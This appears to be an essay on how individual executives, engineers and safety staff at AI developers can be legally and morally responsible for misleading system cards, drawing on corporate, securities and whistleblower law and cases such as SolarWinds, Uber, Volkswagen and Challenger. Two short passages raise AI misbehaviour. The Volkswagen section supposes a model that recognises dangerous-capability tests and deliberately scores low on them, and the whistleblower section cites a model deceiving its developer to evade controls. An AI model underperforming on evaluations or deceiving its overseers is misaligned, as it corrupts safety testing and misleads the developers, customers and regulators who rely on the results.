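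Tsetis bases his argument partly on this area of law. He co-founded a company that sells hair-growth supplements, which food and drug law also covers, and he writes that his personal legal responsibility kept him awake at night. He wants AI executives to face consequences when they release a system despite knowing of serious risks, severely underfund their safety teams, or hide problems from regulators. The *Park* rule goes further. Under it, the chief executive in the running example could be guilty even though the editor had hidden the score of 14 from her. She might argue that she couldn't have corrected a deletion she had no way of noticing. The prosecutor would answer that she could have had a second person compare the card with the test logs.

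### British senior managers

Under Britain's Senior Managers Regime, which started with banks in 2016, a financial firm must get a regulator's approval for each senior manager and provide a written statement of what that person is responsible for. If the firm breaks a rule in that area, the regulator can fine the manager for not taking the steps that someone in the post could reasonably be expected to take. Parliament planned to make managers prove that they had acted reasonably, but dropped the idea before the regime began.

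In April 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers' accounts to a new computer platform, which failed so badly that many people could not access their money. In 2023 a regulator fined Carlos Abarca, formerly TSB's chief information officer, £81,620. It found that he had not done enough to make sure the bank's main supplier was ready, although the supplier had given assurances. An AI company's head of safety who relied on a contractor's unchecked report to tell her board that a model was ready for release would be making much the same mistake.

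For now the regime is only an analogy, because it covers financial firms, not AI developers. It could, however, apply to staff at a financial firm that buys a model. If the bank in the running example were British and bought the model without checking the system card, the manager responsible for the bank's technology might have to explain that to the regulator, but nobody at the developer would have to.

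The Online Safety Act 2023 comes closer to AI because it covers online services. Ofcom, the communications regulator, can demand information from a service and require it to name a senior manager who is in a position to ensure a proper answer. If the company knowingly or recklessly gives a materially false answer, the named manager also commits an offence unless she took all reasonable steps to prevent it. She can go to prison for up to two years, and the prosecutor does not have to prove she knew the answer was false.

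Ofcom said in November 2024 that the Online Safety Act applies to chatbots that search several websites or let users share chatbot output with each other. An AI company with such a product could have to answer Ofcom's questions, for example about how it assessed the risk of harm to children. The offence would cover a false reply but not a misleading system card on the company's website. The act also has little to do with cyberattack thresholds.

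### Chinese fines on the people in charge

Chinese statutes often fine the company and the responsible people in the same article. For serious violations, the Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 lets the authorities fine the company up to 50 million yuan or 5% of its annual turnover. They can also fine the "person directly in charge" and other directly responsible staff between 100,000 and 1 million yuan each, and bar them from senior posts for a time. In July 2022 China's internet regulator fined the ride-hailing company Didi 8.026 billion yuan for violating this and two other data laws. It also fined Cheng Wei, the chairman and chief executive, and Jean Liu, the president, 1 million yuan each.

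Each of those personal fines was about 0.01% of the company's fine, and neither executive can have found it hard to pay. A ban from senior posts would be a heavier penalty. The category of "other directly responsible" staff is wider than any in the British regimes because it does not depend on seniority. It would easily cover the editor in the running example, because he removed the result.

China's 2023 rules on generative AI require providers to tell regulators the truth about matters such as their training data and algorithms. The rules set no personal fines themselves but refer to the penalties in the data and cybersecurity laws, so an executive could be fined over an AI service that mishandles personal data or breaks security rules. A false statement about a model's dangerous abilities would lead to a personal fine only if it also broke one of those laws, so the Chinese rules are mostly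 useful here as a comparison.

### Delaware's duty to act on warning signs

Many large American companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, are incorporated in Delaware, whose courts decide what duties their directors and officers owe the company. Frantz Ward explains that under Delaware's *Caremark* cases, directors can be liable if they never tried to set up a system for reporting a major legal risk to the board, or if they had one and consciously ignored it.

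Claimants usually lose these cases. SolarWinds' board had given two committees the job of overseeing cybersecurity, and neither reported to the full board before hackers broke into the company's products. The Delaware court dismissed the claim in 2022 because this lapse did not amount to bad faith. In *Giuliano v. Grenfell-Gardner* (2025), the court let a claim proceed against the directors of a drug company where violations had accumulated for five years. The company had no committee for compliance with federal drug rules and no process for showing regulators' warning letters to the board.

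In 2021 the same court let shareholders proceed with a suit against Boeing's directors over the 737 MAX, because the board allegedly had no committee or regular procedure for overseeing aircraft safety. The shareholders also cited public assurances about the board's oversight that appeared to be untrue. Insurers paid the $237.5 million settlement. The case is probably the closest precedent for directors of an AI developer, because the judge regarded aircraft safety as central to Boeing's business.

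For a long time, claims for failure of oversight were only about directors. In January 2023, the Delaware Court of Chancery held in a case about McDonald's that officers also have a duty of oversight, normally within their own area. Shareholders alleged that David Fairhurst, the company's global head of human resources, had ignored signs of widespread sexual harassment in its restaurants and had harassed employees himself. The court said that officers must make a good-faith effort to gather information about their area, and must address warning signs or report them to superiors. They are liable only if they fail to do so in bad faith. In March 2023, the court dismissed the case on the separate ground that the decision to sue Fairhurst belonged to the board, so he never had to pay.

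This duty now applies to AI developers in Delaware, because a false statement about catastrophic risk can violate SB 53 and officers may not knowingly let their company break the law. If the evaluator in the running example twice warns the executive in charge of safety that the published card hides a result above the threshold, and he does nothing to correct it because he wants to protect the launch, that looks like bad faith. If he investigates and concludes in good faith that the second test was unsound, he has not breached the duty, even if he is wrong. Damages go to the company, so the bank that relied on the card would get nothing from such a case.

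### The White House accord and the pending bills

On 29 September 2026, six technology executives and President Trump signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* reports that Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, signed for the company instead of Altman.

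The accord commits each company to internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives the reports. The published passages put the obligations on "each company" throughout and do not require any named person to certify a test result, a system card or compliance with the accord. The six signatures therefore resemble an agent's signature on a contract, which binds the company but not the signer. Even the company's obligation is weak, because the accord is voluntary. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the accord also does not establish a common auditor or a single method of testing.

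An executive who signs the company's promise without intending the company to keep it could still be liable, but only to someone who relied on the promise and lost money. The board committee may matter more. An outside auditor's report that a system card is misleading would be a written warning, and directors who received it and did nothing would have trouble defending their inaction in a Delaware court. The committee would also help directors who do their job, because a working oversight system is their best defence.

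The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), introduced in July by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, is the bill in Congress that most resembles the state laws. It defines a frontier developer as an "entity", where California and New York use "person", which makes it even harder to argue that an engineer or chief executive is a developer. Large developers would have to publish a safety framework, comply with it and hire an outside auditor every year. The bill's rules for frameworks include internal governance practices but do not require an officer to sign the framework or certify that the company follows it.

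The government could impose civil or criminal penalties on a company that does not comply, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). A criminal penalty for a company can only be something like a fine or probation. But a general federal statute punishes anyone who helps commit a federal crime, or deliberately causes someone else to do so, as if they had committed it themselves. An executive who knowingly brought about the company's crime might therefore face charges even if the bill never mentioned executives. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed the bill as pending in a House committee in September. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the session ends in early January 2027.

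The AI Kill Switch Act, another House bill from July 2026, would require developers to be able to shut their models down. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI's Recent Cyber Incident Has House Lawmakers Eyeing An 'AI Kill Switch'* reports that its penalties, up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order, would apply only to companies. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reports that Senate negotiators were discussing in September whether to let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable precautions. The reported plan did not include a named signatory, but any employee who knowingly put a false test result into that proof could still be prosecuted under § 1001.

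## Engineers and safety staff below the top

Rules that make people liable for signing a document or holding a certain position mostly apply to executives. An evaluator or editor who signed nothing and holds no such position is normally liable only for their own conduct, so small differences in what they did matter a great deal.

Suppose several employees know that a model scored 14 on its second test, above the threshold of 10. One who reports the score accurately to her manager has made no misrepresentation, whatever her superiors publish later. A colleague who writes a summary for customers giving only the earlier score of 6 has told a half-truth, which can be fraud if he knew it would deceive them. An employee who deletes the 14 from someone else's draft has written nothing false, but American courts treat deliberately hiding a material fact from the other side of a deal much like denying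 it. Someone who only reads the finished model card and stays silent about the missing score is usually not liable.

### SolarWinds and Timothy Brown

In December 2020, SolarWinds disclosed that hackers had hidden malicious code in updates to its network software. The SEC sued the company and Brown in October 2023. Brown ran the security group as a vice-president before the attack and became chief information security officer only afterwards. He did not sign the company's securities filings, but the SEC alleged that he signed internal certificates that senior executives relied on.

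In the security statement on its website, SolarWinds told customers that it gave employees only the access their jobs required and enforced strong passwords. The SEC alleged that many employees had administrator rights they did not need, and that one password was "solarwinds123". It also quoted a 2018 presentation in which Brown warned that the company's security left its critical assets in "a very vulnerable state".

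In July 2024, Paul Engelmayer, a federal judge in New York, dismissed most of the case. He rejected the claims about blog posts and press releases as puffery. He also dismissed the claims about the risk warnings in the company's filings and its first announcement of the hack, and the claim that weak cybersecurity broke the rules on accounting controls. But he let the fraud claims over the security statement proceed against both SolarWinds and Brown, because the SEC had plausibly alleged that the statement was misleading about access and passwords and that Brown knew it.

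A safety framework resembles that security statement because technical staff supply much of its content, it describes specific practices, and the same staff write internal assessments that a claimant can later compare with it. A claimant can check "We test every model with the best available tools" as easily as a sentence about passwords. The resemblance is weaker where a framework promises future action or leaves a decision to expert judgement.

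The SolarWinds case ended without a verdict. McGuireWoods' *SEC voluntarily dismisses landmark enforcement action against SolarWinds and its CISO* (2025) reports that the parties told the court on 2 July 2025 that they had settled in principle. On 20 November they instead asked to dismiss the case permanently, and the defendants gave up any related claims against the SEC. The joint filing did not explain what had changed. According to the SEC's *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025), the agency acted "in the exercise of its discretion", and the decision does not necessarily reflect its position on any other case.

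The dismissal therefore left undecided whether Brown had misled anyone. Claimants can still cite the 2024 ruling, but it does not bind other judges, and it held only that the allegations were sufficient to proceed. By the time of the dismissal, Brown had been a defendant in a fraud case for more than two years.

### Silence and the duty to speak

Silence is fraud only if the person had a duty to speak. In *Chiarella v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court overturned the fraud conviction of Vincent Chiarella, who worked for a New York printer that produced documents for company takeovers. The documents concealed the companies' names, but he identified the targets, bought their shares and made about $30,000. The Court overturned his conviction because he had no relationship with the sellers that obliged him to tell them what he knew. Without this requirement of a duty to speak, almost anyone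 who kept useful information from a stranger could be accused of fraud, including employees who have promised their employer confidentiality.

A duty to speak can come from a statute, a relationship of trust or something the person said earlier. Under section 551 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a party to a business deal who learns that an earlier statement was false or has become misleading must correct it. If the safety lead in the running example honestly told the bank in March that no test had crossed the threshold, and then saw the 14 in April, she should correct herself before the bank signs. An evaluator who never spoke to the bank has nothing to correct, even if she has a moral duty to warn it. SB 53's publication duties do not apply to her because they fall on the developer.

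Even an employee who knows that a colleague has committed a serious crime usually has no duty to report it. To convict someone of misprision of a felony, a federal offence, prosecutors must prove that the defendant took an active step to conceal the crime, as well as failing to report it.

### Uber and Joseph Sullivan

Joseph Sullivan, Uber's chief security officer from 2015 to 2017, was more senior than most safety staff, but his case is relevant to them because his appeal depended partly on whether someone with no personal duty to disclose can be guilty of withholding information. The Ninth Circuit's opinion and the trial judge's ruling, both printed in the *Appendix to the Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026), describe the evidence in detail.

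The FTC was already investigating Uber's data security because of a breach in 2014. On 4 November 2016, Sullivan testified to the agency about the company's practices. Ten days later he received an email from an unknown person, and his team discovered that hackers had got in by much the same method as in 2014 and downloaded about 600,000 driver's licence numbers. Sullivan told a subordinate, "This can't get out."

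Sullivan asked Craig Clark, a company lawyer who reported to him, how to fit the breach into Uber's bug bounty programme, which paid outsiders for reporting security flaws. Uber paid the hackers $100,000, ten times its usual maximum, and had them sign a non-disclosure agreement stating that they had not taken or stored any data. Clark pointed out that this was wrong, and Sullivan told him the wording would stay. Sullivan later approved statements to the FTC that the company's stored data was encrypted, although the breach had shown that some of it was not. In 2017 he told Uber's new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, that the hackers had downloaded nothing.

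Prosecutors charged Sullivan with obstructing the FTC's investigation and with misprision, for concealing the hackers' crime. They added three counts of wire fraud but dropped them before trial. A jury convicted him of both obstruction and misprision in October 2022. He faced up to five years in prison for obstruction and three for misprision, but the judge sentenced him to three years' probation, 200 hours of community service and a $50,000 fine. The Ninth Circuit upheld the convictions in March 2025 and issued an amended opinion that November.

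On appeal, Sullivan argued that the jury might have convicted him merely for keeping quiet, although he personally had no duty to tell the FTC anything. The Ninth Circuit did not decide whether obstruction by withholding information requires such a duty, because Uber had a duty to disclose the breach, and deliberately causing another to commit a federal crime is itself a crime. The judges thought the jury could not realistically have found that Sullivan deliberately withheld the breach without also finding that he caused Uber to withhold it. Sullivan also objected that he had told Travis Kalanick, then Uber's chief executive, whom prosecutors never charged, but the court held that this was not a defence.

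A lawyer's opinion didn't protect Sullivan either. Clark testified that he had thought the incident could count as an authorised bug bounty if the hackers secured the data and signed an agreement. But Sullivan was a former computer-crime prosecutor, and the Ninth Circuit observed that an honest attempt to legalise the hack would have described it accurately. A safety lead who asks the company's lawyer to approve a card can argue convincingly that she acted honestly only if she told him about both tests.

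The U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear Sullivan's case on 29 June 2026 (*Order List*, 2026). His petition was about whether the jury should have been required to find a specific link between his conduct and the FTC's investigation, so the duty to disclose remains unsettled. The Ninth Circuit's ruling still matters to AI staff because that court covers California.

An employee who knows about a hidden test result and does nothing is in a very different position from Sullivan, but one who prepares the company's answers to a federal investigation and leaves the result out may be in a similar position. Destroying the underlying log would be even riskier legally, because federal law provides for up to 20 years in prison for destroying or falsifying a record to obstruct a federal investigation, even one the person only expects.

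### Volkswagen and the defence of following orders

In 2006 Volkswagen engineers realised that a new diesel engine could not meet American limits on nitrogen oxides and still appeal to customers. They wrote software that recognised the official test and turned up the emission controls during it. On the road, some cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount.

James Liang, an engineer, had helped develop the software and later moved to the United States to work on the cars' launch. He also attended meetings with regulators at which colleagues lied about the software. In 2016 he pleaded guilty to one count of conspiracy to defraud the government, defraud customers and violate the Clean Air Act. In August 2017 a federal judge in Detroit sentenced him to 40 months in prison and fined him $200,000, although he had cooperated and prosecutors had asked for three years.

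Oliver Schmidt managed Volkswagen's environmental and engineering office in Michigan until early 2015. That summer he helped colleagues work out how to answer regulators' questions without revealing the software. He pleaded guilty to conspiracy and to a violation of the Clean Air Act. In December 2017 the same judge sentenced him to seven years in prison, the maximum for the two offences together, and fined him $400,000. Schmidt had written to the judge that his superiors, including a company lawyer, had approved a script for his meeting with a Californian regulator.

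Following a script from management is not a defence for someone who knows that it is deceptive. American criminal law excuses people who act under duress, but the threat must normally be of death or serious injury, so the risk of losing a job is not enough. An order can still help the person who followed it. If a manager tells an employee that a test was invalid and the employee believes it, the employee lacks the intent that fraud requires. A judge may also give a minor participant a shorter sentence.

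Unlike Schmidt, another Volkswagen employee told California's regulators that the cars treated emissions differently during tests. He did so in August 2015, against his supervisors' instructions, and prosecutors do not appear to have charged him.

The Volkswagen convictions also show the limits of the maker test from securities law. Liang was probably not the maker of any statement to customers, but a conspirator only has to agree to the crime and intend it to happen. Some conspiracy laws also require a member of the group to take a step towards it. The nearest AI equivalent would be an engineer who deliberately trained a model to recognise tests for dangerous capabilities and score low on them. If the model learned to do this without anyone intending it, the engineers would not be conspirators. But an engineer who discovered the problem and still wrote that the low score reflected the model's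 normal behaviour would be making a false statement.

### Protection for staff who report

Employees who refuse to help with a misleading claim, or who report one, may lose their jobs. SB 53 protects a "covered employee", which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines as someone "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Such incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk and a model that deceives its developer to evade its controls. An evaluator who tests for cyberattack ability probably qualifies, but a software engineer who finds a hidden score while repairing a dashboard may not, because assessing such risks is not part of the job.

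A covered employee can report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager above them or another covered employee with the power to investigate or correct the problem. They need reasonable cause to believe either that the company poses a specific and substantial catastrophic danger or that it has violated the act, for instance by making a misleading statement. The company cannot forbid these reports through contracts or policies. But journalists and customers are not on the list, so an evaluator who sent the second result to the bank could not rely on this protection.

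If an employee shows that her report more likely than not contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove, by the higher standard of clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons. A judge can order temporary relief while the case continues, and she can recover legal fees if she wins.

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists removing contractors from these protections among the changes made to meet opponents' concerns. This is a serious gap because the industry hires outside specialists to test models, and a developer could end a contractor's work after an unwelcome report. EU whistleblower rules are broader, covering self-employed people and contractors' staff as well as employees.

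Other laws fill part of the gap:

| Law | Who it protects | Reports it covers |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Employees responsible for critical safety risks | Catastrophic danger and violations of SB 53 |
| California Labor Code § 1102.5 | Employees generally | Suspected violations of law, including SB 53 |
| Sarbanes-Oxley § 806 | Staff of listed companies and of their contractors | Securities, wire, mail and bank fraud, and violations of SEC rules |
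| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (a bill) | Current and former employees and independent contractors | Weak security around AI technology, violations of federal law, and failure to respond to substantial dangers |

The Sarbanes-Oxley protection covers staff of companies that have registered securities with the SEC or must file reports with it, including AI developers that have gone public. In *Lawson v. FMR* (2014), the Supreme Court extended it to the staff of private firms working for listed companies. It protects them against retaliation by their own employer, but a self-employed tester may have no such employer.

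Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act with members of both parties in May 2025, and Representative Jay Obernolte introduced a House version. Neither chamber appears to have passed the bill, which will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress acts first. It would let dismissed workers seek reinstatement and double back pay. The bill does not specifically address false safety claims, and a misleading card that violated only California law would not be covered unless it also reflected a failure to respond to a substantial danger.

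### Why protection is not immunity

Whistleblower laws bar an employer from punishing an employee for making a report, but they generally do not excuse what the employee did before making it. SB 53 leaves duties under other laws in place, and a judge who grants temporary relief cannot stop the company from disciplining the employee for unrelated conduct. The SEC's whistleblower rules expressly offer no amnesty, although the agency may take cooperation into account.

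Bradley Birkenfeld, a banker at the Swiss bank UBS, told American authorities how the bank helped clients evade tax. He had helped one of those clients himself, and prosecutors said he had not been open about it. A judge sentenced him to 40 months in prison in 2009. In 2012, shortly after his release, the US tax authority paid him a $104 million reward for his information.

An employee, contractor or consultant cannot be held liable under federal trade-secrets law for confidentially giving a trade secret to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law. This immunity would help an evaluator whom the developer sued for handing over test methods, but not a safety lead accused of lying about the results.

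### Written dissent, correction and withdrawal

An employee's written objection is evidence of what she knew and when. If she then takes no further part in the misleading statement, the objection is strong evidence that she did not intend to deceive, but if she continues to help, it can become evidence against her. Betty Vinson, an accountant at WorldCom, objected and considered resigning when her superiors told her to make false accounting entries, but she stayed and made more of them. She pleaded guilty, testified against the chief executive and received a five-month prison sentence.

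An objection also makes it harder for whoever receives it to claim ignorance. "The second test scored 14 and the card leaves it out" does this much better than "I have some concerns about the card". The employee should send the objection to someone who can change the card, and keep to facts she can support. Copying confidential files to a private account is a bad way to preserve evidence, because it may breach her contract and give the company a separate reason to dismiss her.

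Correcting a statement before anyone relies on it usually prevents a fraud claim for compensation. A correction made after the bank has bought the model doesn't reverse the bank's loss, though it may prevent further losses and suggest that the original error was honest. A correction also doesn't erase a completed crime. Someone who lies to a federal agency has committed an offence under § 1001 even if she corrects the lie a week later, although a prosecutor might then decide not to charge her.

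A person can withdraw from a criminal conspiracy only by taking a clear step, such as telling the others or the authorities that they are leaving. In *Smith v. United States* (2013), the Supreme Court held that the defendant must prove withdrawal and noted that passive non-participation does not count. Withdrawal limits responsibility for what the others do later but does not undo the crime of having joined.

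Under Section 11 of the Securities Act, a director or named expert can escape liability for a registration statement by resigning or refusing to act before it takes effect, and telling both the company and the SEC in writing that they will not be responsible for it. An evaluator who had agreed to be named as an expert would therefore need to do more than complain to her manager.

### The evaluator, the safety lead and the editor

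The evaluator is the safest of the three because she reported both scores. She did not have to check the published card, and she does not become liable for fraud by discovering later that it is misleading. If she reports the omission to her manager or the Attorney General, SB 53 probably protects her, provided she is an employee. If a customer asks her whether there were any other tests, she can refer the question to someone else, but she could be liable if she says no.

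The safety lead's honest draft helps her only as long as she doesn't endorse the dishonest version. If she sees before publication that the second result is missing, she should ask in writing for it to be restored. If the company refuses, she should decline to approve the card or present it to customers. If she gives in and answers customers' questions from the published text, her honest draft and her written objection will both count against her.

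The editor's risk comes from the cut he made, not from staying silent. If he made an honest mistake and later learns that the second test was valid, his best course is to tell the company's lawyers and press for a prompt correction, because leaving the card online makes his explanation less believable. If he knew at the time that the cut would mislead customers, an order from the chief executive would not excuse him, but a written order would be strong evidence against her.

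He probably isn't a covered employee under SB 53, since his job is editing, but section 1102.5 would protect him if he reported the misleading card to the Attorney General. The company could still dismiss him for making the cut if it proved by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done so without the report. The bank could still sue him, since his report would not repay any money it lost because of the deception.

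## Moral responsibility when many people produce one false claim

The evaluator in the running example can read the misleading system card and say nothing without committing fraud, because the law gives her no duty to speak to the bank. She may still be morally blameworthy, meaning that she deserves criticism for what she did and should try to put it right. Courts can also punish people who deserve little blame, such as a manager convicted under the *Park* rule for a violation that a subordinate hid from him.

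### The problem of many hands

So many people work on a system card that each can blame somebody else for a false claim in it. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). He was writing about governments, where so many officials contribute to a policy that it is hard to hold any of them morally responsible for it.

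Thompson rejected the two usual solutions, blaming whoever is in charge and blaming the whole group. In the running example, blaming only the chief executive would be unfair if the editor had hidden the score of 14 from her. Blaming everyone would treat the evaluator, who reported both scores, the same as the editor, who cut one. Thompson preferred to ask whether each person helped cause the outcome, and whether ignorance or compulsion excuses them.

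In *Accountability in a computerized society* (1996), the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea of many hands to computing, as one of four barriers to accountability. The other three are that developers treat bugs as unavoidable, people blame the computer as if it had made the decision, and companies own software while refusing liability for it. The standard example of many hands is the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. Programming errors, missing hardware safeguards and poor follow-up of complaints all contributed. Even after the first accidents, the manufacturer told hospitals that the machine could not overdose a patient.

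*Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) revisits Nissenbaum's four barriers to accountability in the context of machine learning. An AI developer could use any of them to excuse a false safety claim. It could say that too many people worked on the card to single anyone out, that the second test was glitchy, that an AI system wrote the summary, or that the customer had accepted a licence disclaiming all warranties.

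### An argument for blaming individuals

The case for blaming a particular employee can be set out in five steps:

1. The published claim deceives people about a danger they face.
2. The employee contributed to the deception.
3. She knew that the claim would deceive them, or had good reason to suspect it.
4. She could have declined or objected at reasonable cost.
5. Anyone who meets these conditions is blameworthy in proportion to how much she contributed and how much she knew.

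The first premise does not require that any harm has occurred yet. A driver who runs a red light has done wrong even if the road was empty, and a bank that underestimates a model's abilities faces a danger it did not agree to. The company might object that every word on the system card is true. Some philosophers think misleading people is less bad than lying to them, because the listener draws the false conclusion herself. That makes little difference here, because the card's readers cannot question the people who wrote it.

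The most common objection to the second premise is "if I hadn't done it, someone else would have". This may well be true, because a company can easily find another editor. Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, replies that if this excuse works for one person, it works for everyone who could have taken that person's place, so nobody is responsible. He therefore adjusts the usual test of causation, under which an act is a cause only if the outcome would not have happened without it. In his version, an act also counts as a cause if it would have been necessary for the outcome had nobody else done something sufficient to produce it. The editor therefore cannot excuse herself by showing that the head of communications was about to delete the same line.

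The excuse that refusing is pointless also tends to become true when everyone accepts it. Suppose any of three people could stop a misleading card by refusing to approve it, and each independently has a 30% chance of refusing. The chance that at least one refuses is about 66%, but it falls to zero if all three decide that refusing is pointless.

Employees can also appeal to divided roles. The editor may say that he only shortened a text, and that judging test results was other people's work. He has a point, because large organisations cannot function unless people rely on one another. If the evaluator tells him a test was invalid, he can normally believe her. But if he knows the result is valid and important, the division of labour does not excuse him for hiding it.

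How one describes the outcome also matters, and Thompson recommends describing it narrowly. Hundreds of people contributed to the model's release, so there is no useful answer to the question of who was responsible for it, but only one or two people removed the score of 14. The engineer who kept the company's servers running helped the company publish the card but had nothing to do with the deception.

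A more serious difficulty is that each person may know only part of what happened. The safety lead may assume that her draft went out unchanged, while the chief executive knows only about the 6. Courts can sometimes combine what different employees know to convict a company, but it would be unfair to blame one person for facts that only her colleagues knew. Thompson accepts ignorance as an excuse unless it is deliberate or negligent. He adds that an executive can be responsible for a mistake she did not foresee if she should have known that mistakes of that kind were likely. If the chief executive has tied bonuses to a launch date, she should expect staff to leave out inconvenient results. She is still partly to blame, though less than an editor who knew exactly what he was hiding.

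Employees often answer the fourth premise by saying they had no choice. Thompson says this usually means that they disliked all their options. He borrows Aristotle's example of a captain in a storm who must throw his cargo overboard or lose the ship. The storm limits the captain's options, but he still chooses between them. The editor had more options than obeying or resigning. He could have asked the evaluator about the second test, put his concern in writing or told the safety lead that he would not make the deletion.

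Losing a job still harms people, some more than others. A senior researcher may have three other offers, while a foreign worker on an American H-1B visa may have to leave the country if she does not find another sponsor within 60 days. People who go outside the company can suffer far more. Tyler Shultz told a regulator that his employer, the blood-testing company Theranos, was deceiving people about its tests. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Business Ethics*, the company's lawyers pursued him and his family, which cost the family hundreds of thousands of dollars. Brian Martin argues in *Don't Blow the Whistle!* that open disclosure usually ends disastrously for the whistleblower and that legal protection usually fails.

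These risks excuse some people more than others. Most people accept that nobody has to ruin themselves to help strangers, but that doesn't mean someone may harm strangers to protect a salary. A serious risk may excuse the evaluator for not correcting a deception that somebody else created. The same risk excuses the editor much less, because he would have created the deception himself. A severe threat could still reduce his blame, and some of the blame would then pass to whoever made the threat.

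In the fifth premise, "in proportion" means only that a person deserves more blame for doing more or knowing more. Colleagues do not divide a fixed amount of blame among themselves, so if ten people knowingly approved the cut, each would be more than a tenth as guilty as a lone editor.

Even when everyone is judged fairly, their faults may look small beside the harm. For example, criminals might use the model to shut down ten hospitals, when the causes at the developer were a hurried edit, an unread final draft and a chief executive who asked too few questions. Thompson admits that blaming individuals for outcomes has limits in such cases. He suggests asking who designed the organisation, or who knew how to fix it and had the power to, but didn't. At the developer, somebody created a process that let one editor remove a test result without anyone else noticing.

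Because the people who designed a process may have left years ago, Thompson wants organisations to make specific people responsible in advance for watching for structural faults and making or recommending changes. These people need to be independent of the managers they oversee but also know the organisation well. He concedes that these aims conflict, because insiders learn most from colleagues they are friendly with. He also finds it ironic to solve the problem of many hands by involving more people.

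### Roger Boisjoly and the Challenger launch

Blaming an editor for hiding a result is different from blaming an evaluator for not exposing him. Philosophers have argued for decades about the duty to speak out, and one of their main test cases is the loss of the space shuttle Challenger.

Roger Boisjoly was an expert on rocket seals at Morton Thiokol, which built the shuttle's booster rockets. From January 1985 he warned managers about the O-rings, the rubber seals between the boosters' segments. On the evening of 27 January 1986, with near-freezing weather forecast for the launch site, Thiokol's engineers unanimously recommended against launching the next morning. *Engineering Codes of Ethics* (Luegenbiehl and Davis, 1992) describes what followed. NASA would not launch without Thiokol's approval but urged the company to reconsider. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice-president for engineering, repeated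 his objections until his boss, Jerald Mason, asked him to think like a manager rather than an engineer. Lund then changed his mind. An O-ring failed the next morning, and all seven astronauts died.

NASA had already postponed the Challenger launch five times. *40 years after Challenger*, from The Public's Radio, reports that NASA officials told the engineers they could not prove the seals would fail. Brian Russell, a Thiokol programme manager, called this an impossible standard of proof, since the engineers were saying only that the cold increased the risk. An AI evaluator would be in a similar position if her managers released every model that she could not prove to be dangerous.

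The senior NASA officials who made the final decision to launch did not know about the engineers' recommendation or their continuing opposition. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* concluded that the officials would probably not have launched if they had known all the facts. Like the bank in the running example, they saw a reassuring conclusion without the evidence against it.

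### De George and Davis on the duty to speak out

The business ethicist Richard De George bases the duty to speak out on preventing serious harm. Lee (2006), in *DeGeorge's Conditions*, quotes his rule of thumb for employees worried about a product's safety. They may go public if the product will do serious and considerable harm, they have told their superiors, and they have exhausted the channels inside the company, including the board. They have a duty to go public only if they also have documents that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer and strong evidence that publicity will prevent the harm.

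On the night before the launch, Boisjoly met the first two conditions. He had not gone to Thiokol's board, but he could hardly have done so between the evening conference call and the launch the next morning. De George's rule, read literally, did not permit him to call a newspaper, although seven lives were at stake. A defender of the rule could reasonably say that employees need to exhaust only the channels they have time for.

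De George would not have required Boisjoly to go public, though. The evidence about the seals was worrying but thin, because hardly anyone had tested them below 40°F. He also had no strong evidence that a public warning would stop the launch. The Rogers Commission's finding suggests that a call to the right official might have worked, but he could not have known that. The rule seems fair to him here, but its weakness is that the duty to go public shrinks as officials become less willing to listen, which is often when outsiders most need the warning.

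Boisjoly did speak out after the accident, when he testified to the Rogers Commission. This is awkward for De George, because testimony could not save people who were already dead. In *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing*, Davis (1996) tests his own theory on the same testimony. He thinks the standard theory faces "a flood of exceptions that seem to swamp the rule", because real whistleblowers often speak after the harm is done, fail to change anything and suffer for it.

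Michael Davis, quoted in Oxford University Press' *Whistleblowing*, holds that the duty to speak out comes from "complicity in wrongdoing rather than from the ability to prevent harm". An employee must speak out if she justifiably believes that her organisation is doing something seriously wrong and that her own work will contribute to it unless she reveals what she knows. On this view, Boisjoly had to testify because his silence would have made him part of a misleading account of the accident.

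The Challenger case supports Davis less clearly than it first appears to. De George can also explain the testimony, because NASA intended to fly the shuttle again and an honest account of the seals could protect later crews. Davis's account is also limited to current insiders. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that many people find this counterintuitive, because it excludes Jeffrey Wigand, who exposed the tobacco company Brown & Williamson, and Edward Snowden.

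The two accounts differ on the developer's staff. The evaluator's own result, the score of 6, is the evidence in the card that misleads the bank, so Davis would say she is becoming complicit, even if a public statement might achieve little. An engineer who finds the score of 14 while repairing a dashboard has contributed nothing to the card, so Davis gives him no duty to reveal it. De George might give him one if he had the test log and good reason to think that customers would act on it.

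Neither account seems complete. Anyone who can easily prevent a serious danger has some reason to do so, and Davis does not explain why the dashboard engineer should care. But De George does not explain why the evaluator should feel more responsible than the engineer. Complicity also helps to explain why she may have to sacrifice more, since she would be ending her own part in a wrong as well as helping strangers. She would normally have to raise the problem inside the company first, because an email to the safety lead might get the missing result restored in an hour.

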